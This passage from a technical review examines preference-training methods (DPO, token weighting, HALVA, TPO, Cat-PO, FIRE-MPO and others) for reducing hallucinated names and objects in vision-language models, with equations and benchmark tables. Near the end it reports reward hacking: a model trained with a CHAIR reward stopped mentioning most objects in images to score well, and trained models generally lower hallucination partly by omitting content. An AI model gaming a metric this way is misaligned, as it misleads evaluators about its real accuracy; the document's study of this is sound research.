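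A contest entry gives a further hint that preference training cannot supply missing names. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25*, trained Llama 3.2-VL to turn a question about an image into a web search. For a photograph of a Volkswagen Beetle, "When does this car stop production?" should become a question that names the Beetle. The team first fine-tuned the model on example searches. They then tried DPO, with searches that led to right answers preferred over searches that led to wrong ones, and also tried GRPO. Neither improved on the fine-tuned model, and the team attributes this to the model's limited knowledge.

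The fine-tuning results fit that explanation. GPT-4o wrote one set of example searches unaided and another after seeing the correct answer, which usually revealed the name. The second set could have supported correct answers to about 60% of questions, compared with 46% for the first. Yet Llama reached about 44% after training on either set, so copying searches that contained the right names did not teach it to recognise new things.

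News captioning would be a good setting for a proper test, because its captions depend heavily on names. *Transform and Tell* (Tran, Mathews and Xie, 2020) presents a captioning system that links words to faces and objects in news photographs. But the news article may contain the person's name, so a model can sometimes match a face to a name in the text instead of recalling it. A test would have to separate matching from recall, since preference training could improve one and not the other.

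### Checking each name separately

Research on text models offers a way to count invented names. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet to find each name, date, citation and similar detail in a long answer and check it by web search. Claude labelled each one supported, not supported or lacking enough information, and the researchers treated the last two as hallucinated. The labels apply to particular words, so a wrong name counts as an error even in an otherwise accurate paragraph.

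The checking was useful but imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a test with planted errors, the system caught 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. If the judge in the naming illustration were this accurate, guessing a name with a 30% chance of being right would score lower on average than giving a generic description. If the judge also gave −1 to correct names that it wrongly flagged, a model would need about a 63% chance of being right before naming scored higher on average.

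Web searches are slow, so the team used the labels to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors as it writes. For token $i$ with internal vector $h_i$, the probe estimates the probability of a hallucination as

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. For Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe scored a hallucinated entity above a supported one about 90% of the time. A method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ did so 71% of the time. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the best probe detected 72% of hallucinated ones. Using probes to stop doubtful answers could meaningfully reduce hallucination, but only by losing about half of the correct answers.

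A web search isn't enough to check whether a model has named the subject of a photograph correctly. The Ponte Vecchio is a real bridge, so a search could support the name even if the photograph shows another bridge. Obeso and colleagues note that their method can miss false relationships between real entities, and a wrong name for a picture is this kind of error. A checker would have to compare the photograph with verified pictures of the named thing, or use a reliable record of where it was taken. Researchers could then count right names, wrong names and generic descriptions on the same images before and after training. They would need all three counts because a model can reduce its wrong names by naming fewer things.

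## Does it help to weight the words that carry the error?

Two captions of a photograph may differ only in the name of a bridge, but a DPO label applies to the whole caption. Token weighting gives more influence on the loss to the words that made one answer worse, or removes the other words from the loss. Models trained this way usually hallucinate less than models trained with plain DPO. However, in most experiments that test token weighting and better preference pairs separately, the better pairs help more.

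### A pair that differs only in a name

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a developer can multiply each token's term by a weight. Let $\ell_t$ be the log ratio between a token's probability under the trained model and under the reference model. With weights $a_t$ for the chosen answer and $b_t$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t a_t\,\ell_t^{\,w} - \beta \sum_t b_t\,\ell_t^{\,l}\Big)$$

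Ordinary DPO sets every weight to 1.

Suppose a photograph shows the Ponte Vecchio. The chosen answer is "This is the Ponte Vecchio at sunset" and the rejected answer is "This is the Rialto Bridge at sunset". Assume each word is one token. As in the earlier dog example, the shared opening "This is the" cancels if its words have the same weights in both answers. The margin then comes from the names and from "at sunset".

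If the name words have a weight of 3, training initially pushes on them three times as hard. But the margin also grows faster, so the pair loses its influence sooner. If $\beta = 0.1$ and only the names' probabilities change, the margin reaches 4 when their log ratios differ by about 13, instead of 40 without the weighting. For a pair like this, weighting the name is much like raising $\beta$.

Weights matter more when the answers differ throughout. Suppose each has 100 words, including a two-word name, and no words cancel.

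| Weight on each name word | Weight on each other word | Name's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 1 | 6% |
| 10 | 1 | 17% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Even with moderate weights, most of the influence on training comes from words unrelated to the error. To concentrate training on the words that carry the error, a developer needs either very uneven weights or preference pairs whose two responses differ in little else.

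### The first word of a wrong name

When a model wrongly writes "Rialto Bridge", the mistake is "Rialto", because "Bridge" will almost certainly follow it. Penalising "Bridge" as well teaches the model not to complete a name it has begun, which could do harm when a photograph does show the Rialto Bridge.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, observed this pattern in text models. During DPO training, the first token of a wrong phrase typically had a low probability, while the tokens that completed the phrase had much higher ones. The researchers argue that the later tokens mostly keep the phrase coherent and so deserve a smaller penalty. Their method, BMC, gives a weight of 1 to words that the two answers share. A word that differs gets

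$$1 + \min\left(\frac{1}{p}, \delta\right)$$

where $p$ is its current probability and $\delta$ is a cap that worked best at about 3. If "Rialto" has a probability of 0.2 and "Bridge" then has 0.98, their weights are 4 and about 2.

This rule would correct confident errors the least, and vision-language models are often very confident of wrong names. If the model gives "Rialto" a probability of 0.9, the weight drops to 2.1. The push on a word's score is also proportional to one minus its probability. The combined push is therefore $4 \times 0.8 = 3.2$ when the model gives the wrong name a probability of 0.2, but only $2.1 \times 0.1 = 0.21$ at 0.9, about 15 times less.

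Weighting by position would avoid this. A developer could give full weight to the first word that differs and less to the rest of the phrase, whatever their probabilities. The full weight has to go to the first differing word rather than the first word of the phrase, because names can start with the same word, as "Saint Peter's" and "Saint Paul's" do.

### Finding the words through corrections and edits

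The most direct way to find the wrong words is to have people mark them. For RLHF-V (2023), annotators corrected the hallucinated segments of a model's answers, and training gave those segments extra weight. In *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that the annotation is expensive and that RLHF-V gives every hallucinated segment the same fixed reward, regardless of how much the segment depends on the image.

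RLHF-V's lasting contribution may be its data, since many later methods train on its corrected answers without using the markings that show which words people changed. Those markings didn't help on AMBER's yes/no questions when Gu and colleagues reproduced RLHF-V on LLaVA-1.5-13B. RLHF-V's F1 was 82.3%, compared with 86.9% for ordinary DPO.

Another option is to create the errors deliberately, so that their position is known from the start. Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment* by replacing selected phrases in correct descriptions, for example changing a white shirt to a black dress. Some replacements were things that often occur alongside the original, and others came from a language model. The team calls its trained models HALVA.

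Let $P_c$ be the probability of a correct phrase and $P_h$ that of the phrase that replaced it, each given the text before it. The loss averages the following over the $N$ edited phrases:

$$\mathcal{L}_a = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{P_c^{(i)}}{P_c^{(i)} + P_h^{(i)}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(\log P_c^{(i)} - \log P_h^{(i)}\big)$$

The second form resembles DPO with $\beta = 1$, applied to each phrase separately and without the reference model. A separate KL term keeps the model close to its starting point. Words outside the edited phrases have zero weight.

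Leaving out the reference model makes training concentrate on the phrases that the model gets wrong. In DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, even if the model already strongly prefers the right answer. In HALVA's loss, a pair has a weight of only 0.02 if the correct phrase is already 50 times as likely as the wrong one. If the wrong phrase, "Rialto Bridge", is 2.5 times as likely as the correct one, "Ponte Vecchio", the weight is 0.71.

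On LLaVA-1.5-7B, HALVA lowered CHAIRs from 50.0% to 41.4% and AMBER's Hal from 36.4% to 32.2%. The 13B model barely changed on captions, with Hal going from 30.5% to 30.4%. The gains were much bigger on AMBER's yes/no questions, where F1 rose from 74.7% to 83.4% for the 7B model and from 73.1% to 86.5% for the 13B model. The 21,500 training examples included yes/no questions with reversed answers, which probably explains part of the F1 gain.

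HA-DPO, which applies DPO to whole answers, reduced the 7B model's CHAIRs further, to 38.2%, but its captions also covered fewer objects than HALVA's. These results therefore don't show which approach makes a model more accurate.

### Using the image to find the words

Methods that need no marked errors often look for words that depend on the image. Gu and colleagues add noise to the image and measure how far each token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, falls:

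$$s_t = \text{logit}(y_t \mid m, q, y_{<t}) - \text{logit}(y_t \mid m_{\text{noisy}}, q, y_{<t})$$

A word like "glass" should have a high $s_t$ if the model is using the picture, while "the" should be close to zero. Their method, TPO, turns this into

$$c_t = \begin{cases} 0.5 + \sigma(s_t) & \text{in the chosen answer} \\ 1.5 - \sigma(s_t) & \text{in the rejected answer} \end{cases}$$

The researchers describe $c_t$ as a reward that multiplies each token's probability. Inside the logarithm, multiplication becomes addition, so each token's term in the margin changes from $\ell_t$ to

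$$\ell_t + \log \frac{c_t^{\theta}}{c_t^{\text{ref}}}$$

TPO therefore adds a bonus when a token comes to depend more on the image than it did under the reference model, rather than weighting tokens as the general formula does. If $s_t$ for "Ponte" rises from 0 to 2, the bonus is 0.32, whereas doubling the word's probability would add 0.69.

The bonus favours a higher $s_t$ in both answers, even for the wrong name. Much like the image loss in mDPO, it also compares the same word given an intact image and a damaged one, so a model could get some of the bonus by recognising noise.

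Some evidence suggests that TPO makes models use the image more. HallusionBench is a set of questions about images, and people have edited some of the images so that prior knowledge gives the wrong answer. On the edited images, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 41.2% before training, 37.2% after DPO and 48.4% after TPO. On the original images, TPO lowered the score from 42.6% to 41.8%. On MMHalBench, the hallucination rate was 51.0% after TPO and 58.3% after DPO on the same RLHF-V pairs.

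Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-PO*, avoid damaging the image. They score each token in three ways, using the model's own attention and representations:

- Global relevance is the total attention from the token to the image patches, $\sum_j a_{t,j}$.
- Local relevance measures how concentrated that attention is. It is $1 - H(P_t)/\log N_p$, where $H$ is the entropy of the attention over $N_p$ patches.
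- Semantic relevance is the cosine similarity between the token's embedding and the average of the patch vectors, weighted by attention.

After scaling these to between 0 and 1, they combine them into a single score $s_t$ and compute weights as

$$a_t = \lambda_{\text{ref}} + \tanh(s_t), \qquad b_t = \lambda_{\text{ref}} + 1 - \tanh(s_t)$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{ref}}$ is a constant base weight. Words that match the image count more in the chosen answer and less in the rejected one, on the theory that hallucinated words match the image poorly.

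That theory is reasonable for an absent fork but not for a wrong name. "Rialto" refers to a bridge that is plainly in the picture, so it could easily get a relevance of 0.8. Its weight in the rejected answer would be $\lambda_{\text{ref}} + 0.34$. The word "at", with a relevance of perhaps 0.1, would get $\lambda_{\text{ref}} + 0.90$, so the method would penalise this harmless word more than the wrong name.

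The different weights also stop the terms for shared opening words from cancelling. If "the" has a relevance of 0.1 in both answers, its net weight is $0.10 - 0.90 = -0.80$, so training lowers its probability even though it is correct in both. Cat-PO includes a KL penalty at every token, which should counteract this.

The KL penalty turns out to matter a great deal. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

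| Training | AMBER Hal (%) | MMHalBench hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.3 | 58.3 |
| Cat-PO, attention scores only | 25.9 | 55.0 |
| Cat-PO, similarity scores only | 27.7 | 47.0 |
| Cat-PO without the KL penalty | 26.9 | 53.0 |
| Cat-PO | 23.7 | 42.0 |

Without the KL penalty, the weights lowered Hal by only 0.4 points. The same ablation doesn't include DPO with the KL penalty but without the weights, so it can't show how much the weights add to the full method. A separate test suggests that the choice of words matters, as weighting the 30% of tokens with the highest scores worked clearly better than weighting the 30% with the lowest.

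### Weighting by severity or by gradient

*Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Xu, Zhu and colleagues, gives more weight to errors that a model fails to recognise. GPT-4V finds the wrong sentences in the model's answer, explains each error and corrects it. The researchers then ask the model whether each wrong sentence contains a hallucination. A sentence scores 0.5 if the model answers yes, 1 if it answers yes only after receiving GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if it still doesn't recognise the error.

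They multiply this by a second score, which starts at 1, rises by 0.5 for each additional type of error and increases by a further 20% if an object is wrong. If the model insists that the bridge is the Rialto, and GPT-4V classes this as an object error, the sentence's severity is $1.5 \times 1.2 = 1.8$. The severity $s$ of the whole answer is the average over its wrong sentences, weighted by length. The method, HD-DPO, uses it as follows:

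$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HD-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - s\,\hat r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

HD-DPO thus weights the entire rejected answer. "This is the" gets the same extra penalty as "Rialto", and because the chosen answer keeps a weight of 1, the shared opening no longer cancels. When the severity is above 1, HD-DPO also increases the weight of rejected answers, whereas ACPO reduces it to protect the chosen ones.

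A second component multiplies the vectors of the relevant image patches by the error's severity, $s$, during training. The aim is to focus the model on those regions, but a mild error with $s = 0.5$ would shrink the vectors instead.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, a method for text models, ask what would happen to the chosen answer if training penalised a given word. For each rejected token they compute the gradient $g_t$ of its log-probability. They compare it with $g_{\text{pair}}$, a combined gradient for the chosen answer, and with $g_{\text{all}}$, the average of these over the whole dataset:

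$$s_t = \max\big(g_t \cdot g_{\text{pair}},\; g_t \cdot g_{\text{all}}\big), \qquad b_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_k |s_k|}\right)$$

If the gradients point the same way, penalising the word would also make good answers less likely, so the word gets a small weight. Tokens in the chosen answer keep a weight of 1.

The landmark pair shows why this could pick out the first wrong word. "Ponte" and "Rialto" follow the same text, so both gradients at the output layer start from the same probabilities $p$. Their dot product there is proportional to

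$$\sum_k p_k^2 - p_{\text{Ponte}} - p_{\text{Rialto}}$$

With probabilities of 0.2 for "Ponte", 0.5 for "Rialto" and very little for any other single word, this is $0.29 - 0.7 = -0.41$. The words conflict, which raises the weight on "Rialto". By contrast, "at sunset" occurs in both answers in similar contexts, so its gradients should agree and its weight should fall. The $-0.41$ is only one contribution to the full score, which also includes the rest of the chosen answer.

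On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, GAW-PO scored 0.97 points higher than DPO on average across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. It also kept improving at low values of $\beta$, where DPO got sharply worse.

Some of this gain may come from a weaker penalty on rejected answers rather than from choosing the right words. The formula divides each score by the largest one in the answer, so every weight falls between 0.27 and 0.73. Even the most harmful word gets under three quarters of the usual penalty, and a neutral one gets half. The weaker penalty could by itself make training more stable. The gain also may not carry over to images.

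### Does the model's own judgement reinforce what it already knows?

TPO and Cat-PO rely on the model being trained to identify the important words. Zhang, Mao and colleagues object in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) that this favours what the model already perceives. In their example, an image shows men and ships. The model's prediction of "men" depends strongly on the image, so that word gets a large weight. "Ships" gets little weight because the model hardly uses the image to predict it, even though that is where the model most needs to improve.

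Their method, UE-DPO, looks for words the model should have read from the image but didn't. It uses a noisy copy of the image to find $\hat y_t$, the word that the model would predict mostly from language habits. It then compares that word with the actual word $y_t$, with the clear image as input:

$$u_t = \text{logit}(\hat y_t \mid m, q, y_{<t}) - \text{logit}(y_t \mid m, q, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the model predicts "Rialto" from the noisy image. If it still gives "Rialto" a logit of 6 and "Ponte" only 4 when the image is clear, then $u_t = 2$, and "Ponte" is a word that it has failed to connect with the picture. Among the 40% of chosen tokens that depend least on the image, those with a high $u_t$ get extra weight:

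$$a_t = 1 + \alpha\,\sigma\left(\frac{u_t - \mu}{\varsigma}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\varsigma$ adjust for the typical level and spread of $u_t$ in these tokens, and $\alpha$ is 0.3 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the rejected answer, UE-DPO lowers the weight on uncertain tokens that depend on the image, so that training doesn't erase the visual abilities the model has already learned.

After training on RLHF-V data, the Hal score on AMBER was 22.9% with DPO and 17.4% with UE-DPO. Nearly all of the improvement came from the chosen answers, since changing the weights only in those answers gave 17.1%. UE-DPO also worked on a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where Hal was 44.4% before training, 22.6% after DPO and 14.7% after UE-DPO.

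These results are hard to attribute to the choice of words. UE-DPO multiplies the trained model's log-probabilities by the weights but leaves the reference model's unchanged, so the margin starts below zero. If the emphasised words in the chosen answer have a total log-probability of −40 and an average weight of 1.2, they alone put the starting margin at −0.8. The pair's training weight is then 0.69 instead of 0.5. Stronger training on every pair could explain part of the gain.

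A comparison with TPO also gives the objection little support. TPO favours dependence on the image, while UE-DPO emphasises the words in the preferred response that depend on it least. If reinforcing familiar details seriously limited TPO, UE-DPO should do much better. On LLaVA-1.5-13B with the same data, TPO and UE-DPO had F1 scores of 88.0% and 88.2% on AMBER's yes/no questions, and hallucination rates of 46% and 45% on MMHalBench.

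UE-DPO could itself teach a model to hallucinate. Zhang and colleagues show an example in which the method gave more weight to the words "other people" because the model could barely make out some figures in the distance. The people were really there, but if the vision encoder can't capture them, the extra weight can only teach the model to mention people in such scenes without seeing them. The researchers acknowledge that the model's limited perception of tiny objects may constrain the method. The fall in Hal suggests that this effect did not dominate in practice.

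HD-DPO addresses the same concern and also questions the model, but it gives the most weight to errors that the model cannot recognise. The errors come from GPT-4V.

### Where the reward goes in a medical report

A single word, such as "left", can make a medical report right or wrong. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues, whose experiment on answer style was discussed earlier, also tested whether preference training changes the clinically important words.

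The FIRE-MPO researchers compared their trained model with one trained with DPO and one trained with MMedPO, which weights each preference pair by its clinical importance. All three models scored the same chest X-ray reports. An automatic tagger separated medical words, such as findings and body parts, from the rest. For each report, the researchers added up $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the medical words and recorded which model gave the highest total. They then did the same for the other words. For reports with medical errors, they recorded which model gave the lowest total.

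| Reports in which each model came first | DPO (%) | MMedPO (%) | FIRE-MPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical words, correct reports | 14.0 | 27.0 | 59.0 |
| Other words, correct reports | 36.2 | 33.4 | 30.4 |
| Medical words, incorrect reports | 16.5 | 25.1 | 58.4 |
| Other words, incorrect reports | 34.8 | 33.6 | 31.6 |

Of the three models, FIRE-MPO gave medical words the highest reward in 59% of correct reports, and DPO did in 14%. If the method made no difference, each model would do so in a third of the reports. The other words serve as a control. A model that had simply moved further from the reference model would tend to give the highest reward to both kinds of word, and FIRE-MPO did not.

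A token's implicit reward includes the change in the value of the unfinished answer, so rewards at different positions aren't comparable. Rewards for the same word after the same text can be compared across models, which is why the researchers compare models rather than words.

The 14% therefore reflects DPO's ranking, not the share of its reward that goes to medical words, and would be the same whether DPO came last by a little or by a lot. The incorrect reports also came from FIRE-MPO's own preference pairs, which may have favoured FIRE-MPO. And a model can give the word "left" more reward in a fixed report without writing more accurate reports.

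#### Training only on the words that differ

FIRE-MPO uses pairs in which an outside model has changed only the clinically important words. Let $S^+$ and $S^-$ be the positions of those words in the chosen and rejected answers, $\hat r_i$ the implicit reward of a single token, $m$ the original image and $m'$ a damaged copy. The ranking loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in S^+} \hat r_i(m, y_w) - \sum_{i \in S^-} \hat r_i(m, y_l)\Big) - \gamma \log \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in S^-} \hat r_i(m', y_l) - \sum_{i \in S^+} \hat r_i(m', y_w)\Big)$$

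Words outside these positions have no weight in the ranking loss, though a KL regulariser limits how far the model can move. The second part, which has a tenth of the weight of the first ($\gamma = 0.1$), reverses the preference when the image no longer shows the evidence.

To make $m'$, the researchers use GPT-4o-mini to turn each question and its answer into a short phrase such as "brain infarction". A segmentation model finds the region the phrase describes, and the researchers add strong noise only to that region. If the question concerns the whole image or the segmentation model finds nothing, they add weaker noise everywhere.

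The second part of the loss discourages lucky guesses by favouring a wrong answer over the right one when the image is damaged. If the right answer is "left lung" and the rejected one is "right lung", it makes "right lung" relatively more likely. The researchers say that this compels the model to refrain from a definite answer when the evidence is missing, but nothing in the loss favours "I can't tell".

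The localised damage seems to matter. The average score over three benchmarks was 69.3 without the second part and 69.7 with it. Cropping the image instead of adding noise to the lesion lowered the average to 61.7, and using a black image lowered it to 60.7, both much worse than using no damaged image.

The table gives the main results for a medical model and a general one. GREEN measures the clinical accuracy of chest X-ray reports. RRPO is an earlier method that also restricts the reward to the words that differ, but does not use a second image.

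| Model and training | SLAKE, open questions (%) | VQA-RAD, open questions (%) | GREEN score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 47.5 | 40.5 | 71.6 | 61.2 |
| With DPO | 55.4 | 39.5 | 71.7 | 64.5 |
| With RRPO | 59.1 | 43.7 | 78.8 | 68.2 |
| With FIRE-MPO | 61.3 | 45.3 | 80.7 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 56.2 | 40.0 | 72.2 | 63.2 |
| With DPO | 50.8 | 38.9 | 71.1 | 62.7 |
| With RRPO | 60.1 | 41.6 | 73.3 | 65.3 |
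| With FIRE-MPO | 60.3 | 41.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 |

FIRE-MPO had the best average on both models, 5.3 and 4.7 points above DPO. RRPO achieved more than half of that gain on each model. On Qwen3-VL-4B, DPO made the model slightly worse overall, while FIRE-MPO and RRPO, which both concentrate on the differing words, improved it.

### Do the weights or the data deserve the credit?

FIRE-MPO changes both the preference pairs and the loss. To separate their effects, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues trained the medical model with every combination of three kinds of pair and three losses, and measured accuracy on SLAKE.

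| Preference pairs | DPO loss (%) | MMedPO loss (%) | FIRE-MPO loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers in the reference style | 62.0 | 63.0 | 63.8 |
| MMedPO pairs | 63.4 | 65.8 | 66.5 |
| FIRE-MPO pairs | 64.3 | 66.3 | 68.1 |

Compared with the top-left result, better pairs alone add 2.3 points, the better loss alone adds 1.8, and the two together add 6.1, which is more than the sum of their separate gains. This makes sense, because a loss that counts only the differing words is most useful when those words carry the error. But the FIRE-MPO loss also includes the damaged images and the KL regulariser, so weighting does not account for all of its contribution.

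The text experiments by Jiang and colleagues better isolate the effect of the weights. They had GPT-4 make a new chosen answer by correcting the rejected one, using the original chosen answer as a guide. They tested the new pairs and the BMC weights separately. The first column below gives average accuracy on question answering, and the second gives the length-adjusted rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's.

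| Training | Question answering (%) | Instruction following (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.3 | 16.0 |
| Weights only | 62.5 | 17.7 |
| New pairs only | 63.4 | 20.6 |
| Both | 65.1 | 22.4 |

The new pairs helped more than the weights on both tasks, but the weights still added a further 1.7 or 1.8 points. How the team chose the weights also mattered. When an outside language model scored each token's importance, the trained model reached only 61.5% on question answering, barely above DPO.

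The direction of the editing also mattered. Inserting errors into the good answer, as HALVA does, lowered the instruction-following score from 22.4% to 18.9%. The researchers suspect that language models are bad at imitating the subtle mistakes other models make.

Most of HD-DPO's improvement on captions came from the training data. LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRs was 47.3% before training and 6.1% after plain DPO on 5,000 random images with GPT-4V's corrections. Choosing images that tend to cause hallucinations lowered it to 5.6%, the severity weights to 4.5% and the weighted image regions to 4.1%. The weights mattered more on MMHalBench, where they lowered the hallucination rate from 49% to 44%. Xu and colleagues don't report object recall, so the 4.1% could partly reflect captions that mention fewer objects.

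UE-DPO's advantage over plain DPO was much smaller with better data. With training on RLHF-V, its Hal score on AMBER was 5.5 points lower than plain DPO's. With about 16,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, the difference was 0.9 points (12.5% against 13.4%). Plain DPO on this larger dataset also beat UE-DPO on RLHF-V. EMPO's token weights likewise made little difference on Object HalBench.

Differences between training runs are another complication. The next table shows two pairs of results for the same model (LLaVA-1.5-7B) and the same data (RLHF-V).

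| Training | Reported by | AMBER Hal (%) | MMHalBench hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Zheng and colleagues | 27.3 | 58.3 |
| Cat-PO | Zheng and colleagues | 23.7 | 42.0 |
| DPO | Zhang and colleagues | 22.9 | 60 |
| UE-DPO | Zhang and colleagues | 17.4 | 48 |

On AMBER, the second DPO run did better than Cat-PO. The two DPO runs differ by 4.4 points, which is more than Cat-PO's gain over the first run. Both methods show a clearer benefit on MMHalBench, but it has only 96 questions, so a ten-point difference is about ten answers. A convincing test would tune plain DPO as carefully as the new method and repeat both with several random seeds.

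### When the wrong words get the weight

Weighting also strengthens the effect of labelling mistakes. Suppose a labeller confuses the two bridges and marks "Rialto Bridge" as correct for a photograph of the Ponte Vecchio. In two unrelated 100-word captions, ordinary DPO would give the mistaken name about 2% of the total weight, while a loss that counts only the marked phrase would give it all of the weight.

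When many pairs cover the same thing, correct labels can offset such mistakes. If 80% of the pairs about a landmark have the right label and 20% have the names reversed, the net push towards the right name is 60% of what it would be with perfect labels. The weight scales both kinds of pair equally, so it doesn't change this proportion. But a rare landmark may appear in only one pair. If that pair's label is wrong, nothing offsets it, and greater weight helps the model learn the wrong name.

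In a manual check, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V, their labeller, detected and corrected hallucinations with 93.5% accuracy. That is good for everyday scenes, but a labeller may lack the knowledge needed to check a name. Errors inserted on purpose avoid this problem only if the replacement is actually wrong. Replacing "fork" with "knife" in a correct caption produces a false error label if there is also a knife on the table that nobody has annotated.

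Selecting words by comparing two texts can also give weight to harmless changes. BMC gives extra weight to every word the editor changes, even when "picture" simply becomes "photo". Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues try to prevent this by telling their editing model that a change of synonym doesn't count. They warn that errors from their outside models may carry over into training on specialised tasks, and that reliable segmentation may not be available for rare diseases. The automatic tools are therefore least able to mark the right words in the cases where the model has the most to learn.

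## Do trained models see better, or do they mention less?

Trained models mostly mention less, at least in the versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B studied most closely. Preference training lowers the share of invented objects in captions, but the captions also leave out more of what is there. On MSCOCO photographs, the model without preference training can achieve over half of this reduction by ending its captions sooner. Some real improvement remains, and one trained version, RLAIF-V, shows clear signs of relying more on the image.

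### Leaving out the doubtful objects

Take the earlier caption, "A bowl of broccoli on a dining table, with a cup and a fork." Suppose that over many similar pictures, the model is right 95% of the time about the bowl, the broccoli and the table, 70% of the time about the cup and 40% of the time about the fork.

| Objects the model mentions | Average number right | Average share wrong |
|---|---|---|
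| All five | 3.95 | 21% |
| All except the fork | 3.55 | 11% |
| Only the bowl, broccoli and table | 2.85 | 5% |

The model's ability to recognise objects is the same in every row, and only the confidence threshold for mentioning them rises. This lowers CHAIRi by about three quarters, but the caption also loses over a quarter of its correct objects.

Some users would prefer the shorter list, so this caution has value, but it doesn't mean the model has become better at telling a fork from a knife.

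### Training on CHAIR itself

CHAIR-DPO, from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025), uses the CHAIR measure as its training target. The model writes two answers to a question about an image, an object detector lists what is in the image, and the answer with the lower CHAIRi becomes the preferred one. The rest is ordinary DPO. The method is cheap because it needs no human annotators or GPT-4V.

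This ranking doesn't reward an answer for naming more of the objects in the image. An answer that names two real objects has a CHAIRi of 0, so it ranks above one that names nine real objects and one invented one. Two answers without errors tie, even if one names two real objects and the other names nine. The researchers drop tied pairs because CHAIR can't rank them, but this pair could have taught the model to include more. Repeating a correct object can also improve the score of an answer that contains an error.

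Reinforcement learning with CHAIR as the reward gives a much worse result. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained InstructBLIP, an open model from 2023, with either $1 - \text{CHAIRi}$ or an F1 score as the reward. The F1 score combines the share of mentioned objects that are real with object recall.

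| Reward | Mentioned objects that are real (%) | Recall (%) | CHAIRs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.9 | 71.3 | 60.9 |
| CHAIR | 93.7 | 20.6 | 14.4 |
| F1 | 93.2 | 70.2 | 17.8 |

With the CHAIR reward, the model stopped mentioning most of what was in the picture, which is reward hacking in the strict sense. The F1 reward (last row) made captions almost as accurate with hardly any loss of recall, so accuracy did not require these omissions.

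Nguyen and colleagues trained each model only once, and the F1 reward used the same kind of MSCOCO labels as the test. The reward also checks only whether an object is present, not how many there are. In one of the team's examples, the original model describes a pair of zebras and the trained model describes several. The two descriptions can't both be right, but the reward treats them the same.

### Stopping the untrained model early

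In November 2026, Lee tested how much of a preference-trained model's improvement could come from leaving things out, using four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. RLAIF-V was trained on another open model's feedback, and CHAIR-DPO was trained on the ranking just described. CSR was trained on the model's scores for its own answers, adjusted with CLIP. HA-DPO was trained using rejected answers with inserted hallucinations.

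As a control, Lee made the untrained LLaVA stop sooner by adding a constant to the score of the token that ends its text. LLaVA chose the most probable token at every step, so the result is exactly its usual caption, cut short. Cutting a caption can't improve the model's vision, so any fall in CHAIRi must come from omission.

For each trained version, Lee raised the constant until the untrained model's recall matched the trained version's. Lee chose the constant using half of the images and measured the result on the other half. The table gives results for 500 MSCOCO images.

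| Model | CHAIRi (%) | Recall (%) | CHAIRi of untrained LLaVA stopped at that recall (%) | Words per caption | Kinds of object per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaVA | 14.4 | 80.5 | n/a | 89.7 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 7.6 | 93.4 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 6.3 | 77.6 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 6.8 | 75.1 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 76.2 | 10.6 | 83.5 | 2.8 |

Write $H_0$ for the untrained model's CHAIRi, $H$ for the trained model's, and $S$ for the CHAIRi of the untrained model stopped at the same recall. The share of the gain that early stopping reproduces is

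$$s = \frac{H_0 - S}{H_0 - H}$$

For RLAIF-V, training lowered CHAIRi by 11.0 points and early stopping lowered it by about 6.7, so $s$ is 61%.

| Model | Matched on recall, first 500 images (%) | Matched on recall, another 500 images (%) | Matched on length, first 500 images (%) | Matched on coverage, AMBER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 61 | 58 | 0 | 20 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 77 | 61 | 14 | 64 |
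| CSR | 86 | 74 | 22 | 103 |

Matching the number of words reproduces far less of the improvement, because the trained captions are still long. RLAIF-V writes slightly more words than the untrained model but names a third fewer kinds of object. A researcher who controlled only for length would therefore conclude that almost all of the improvement was real.

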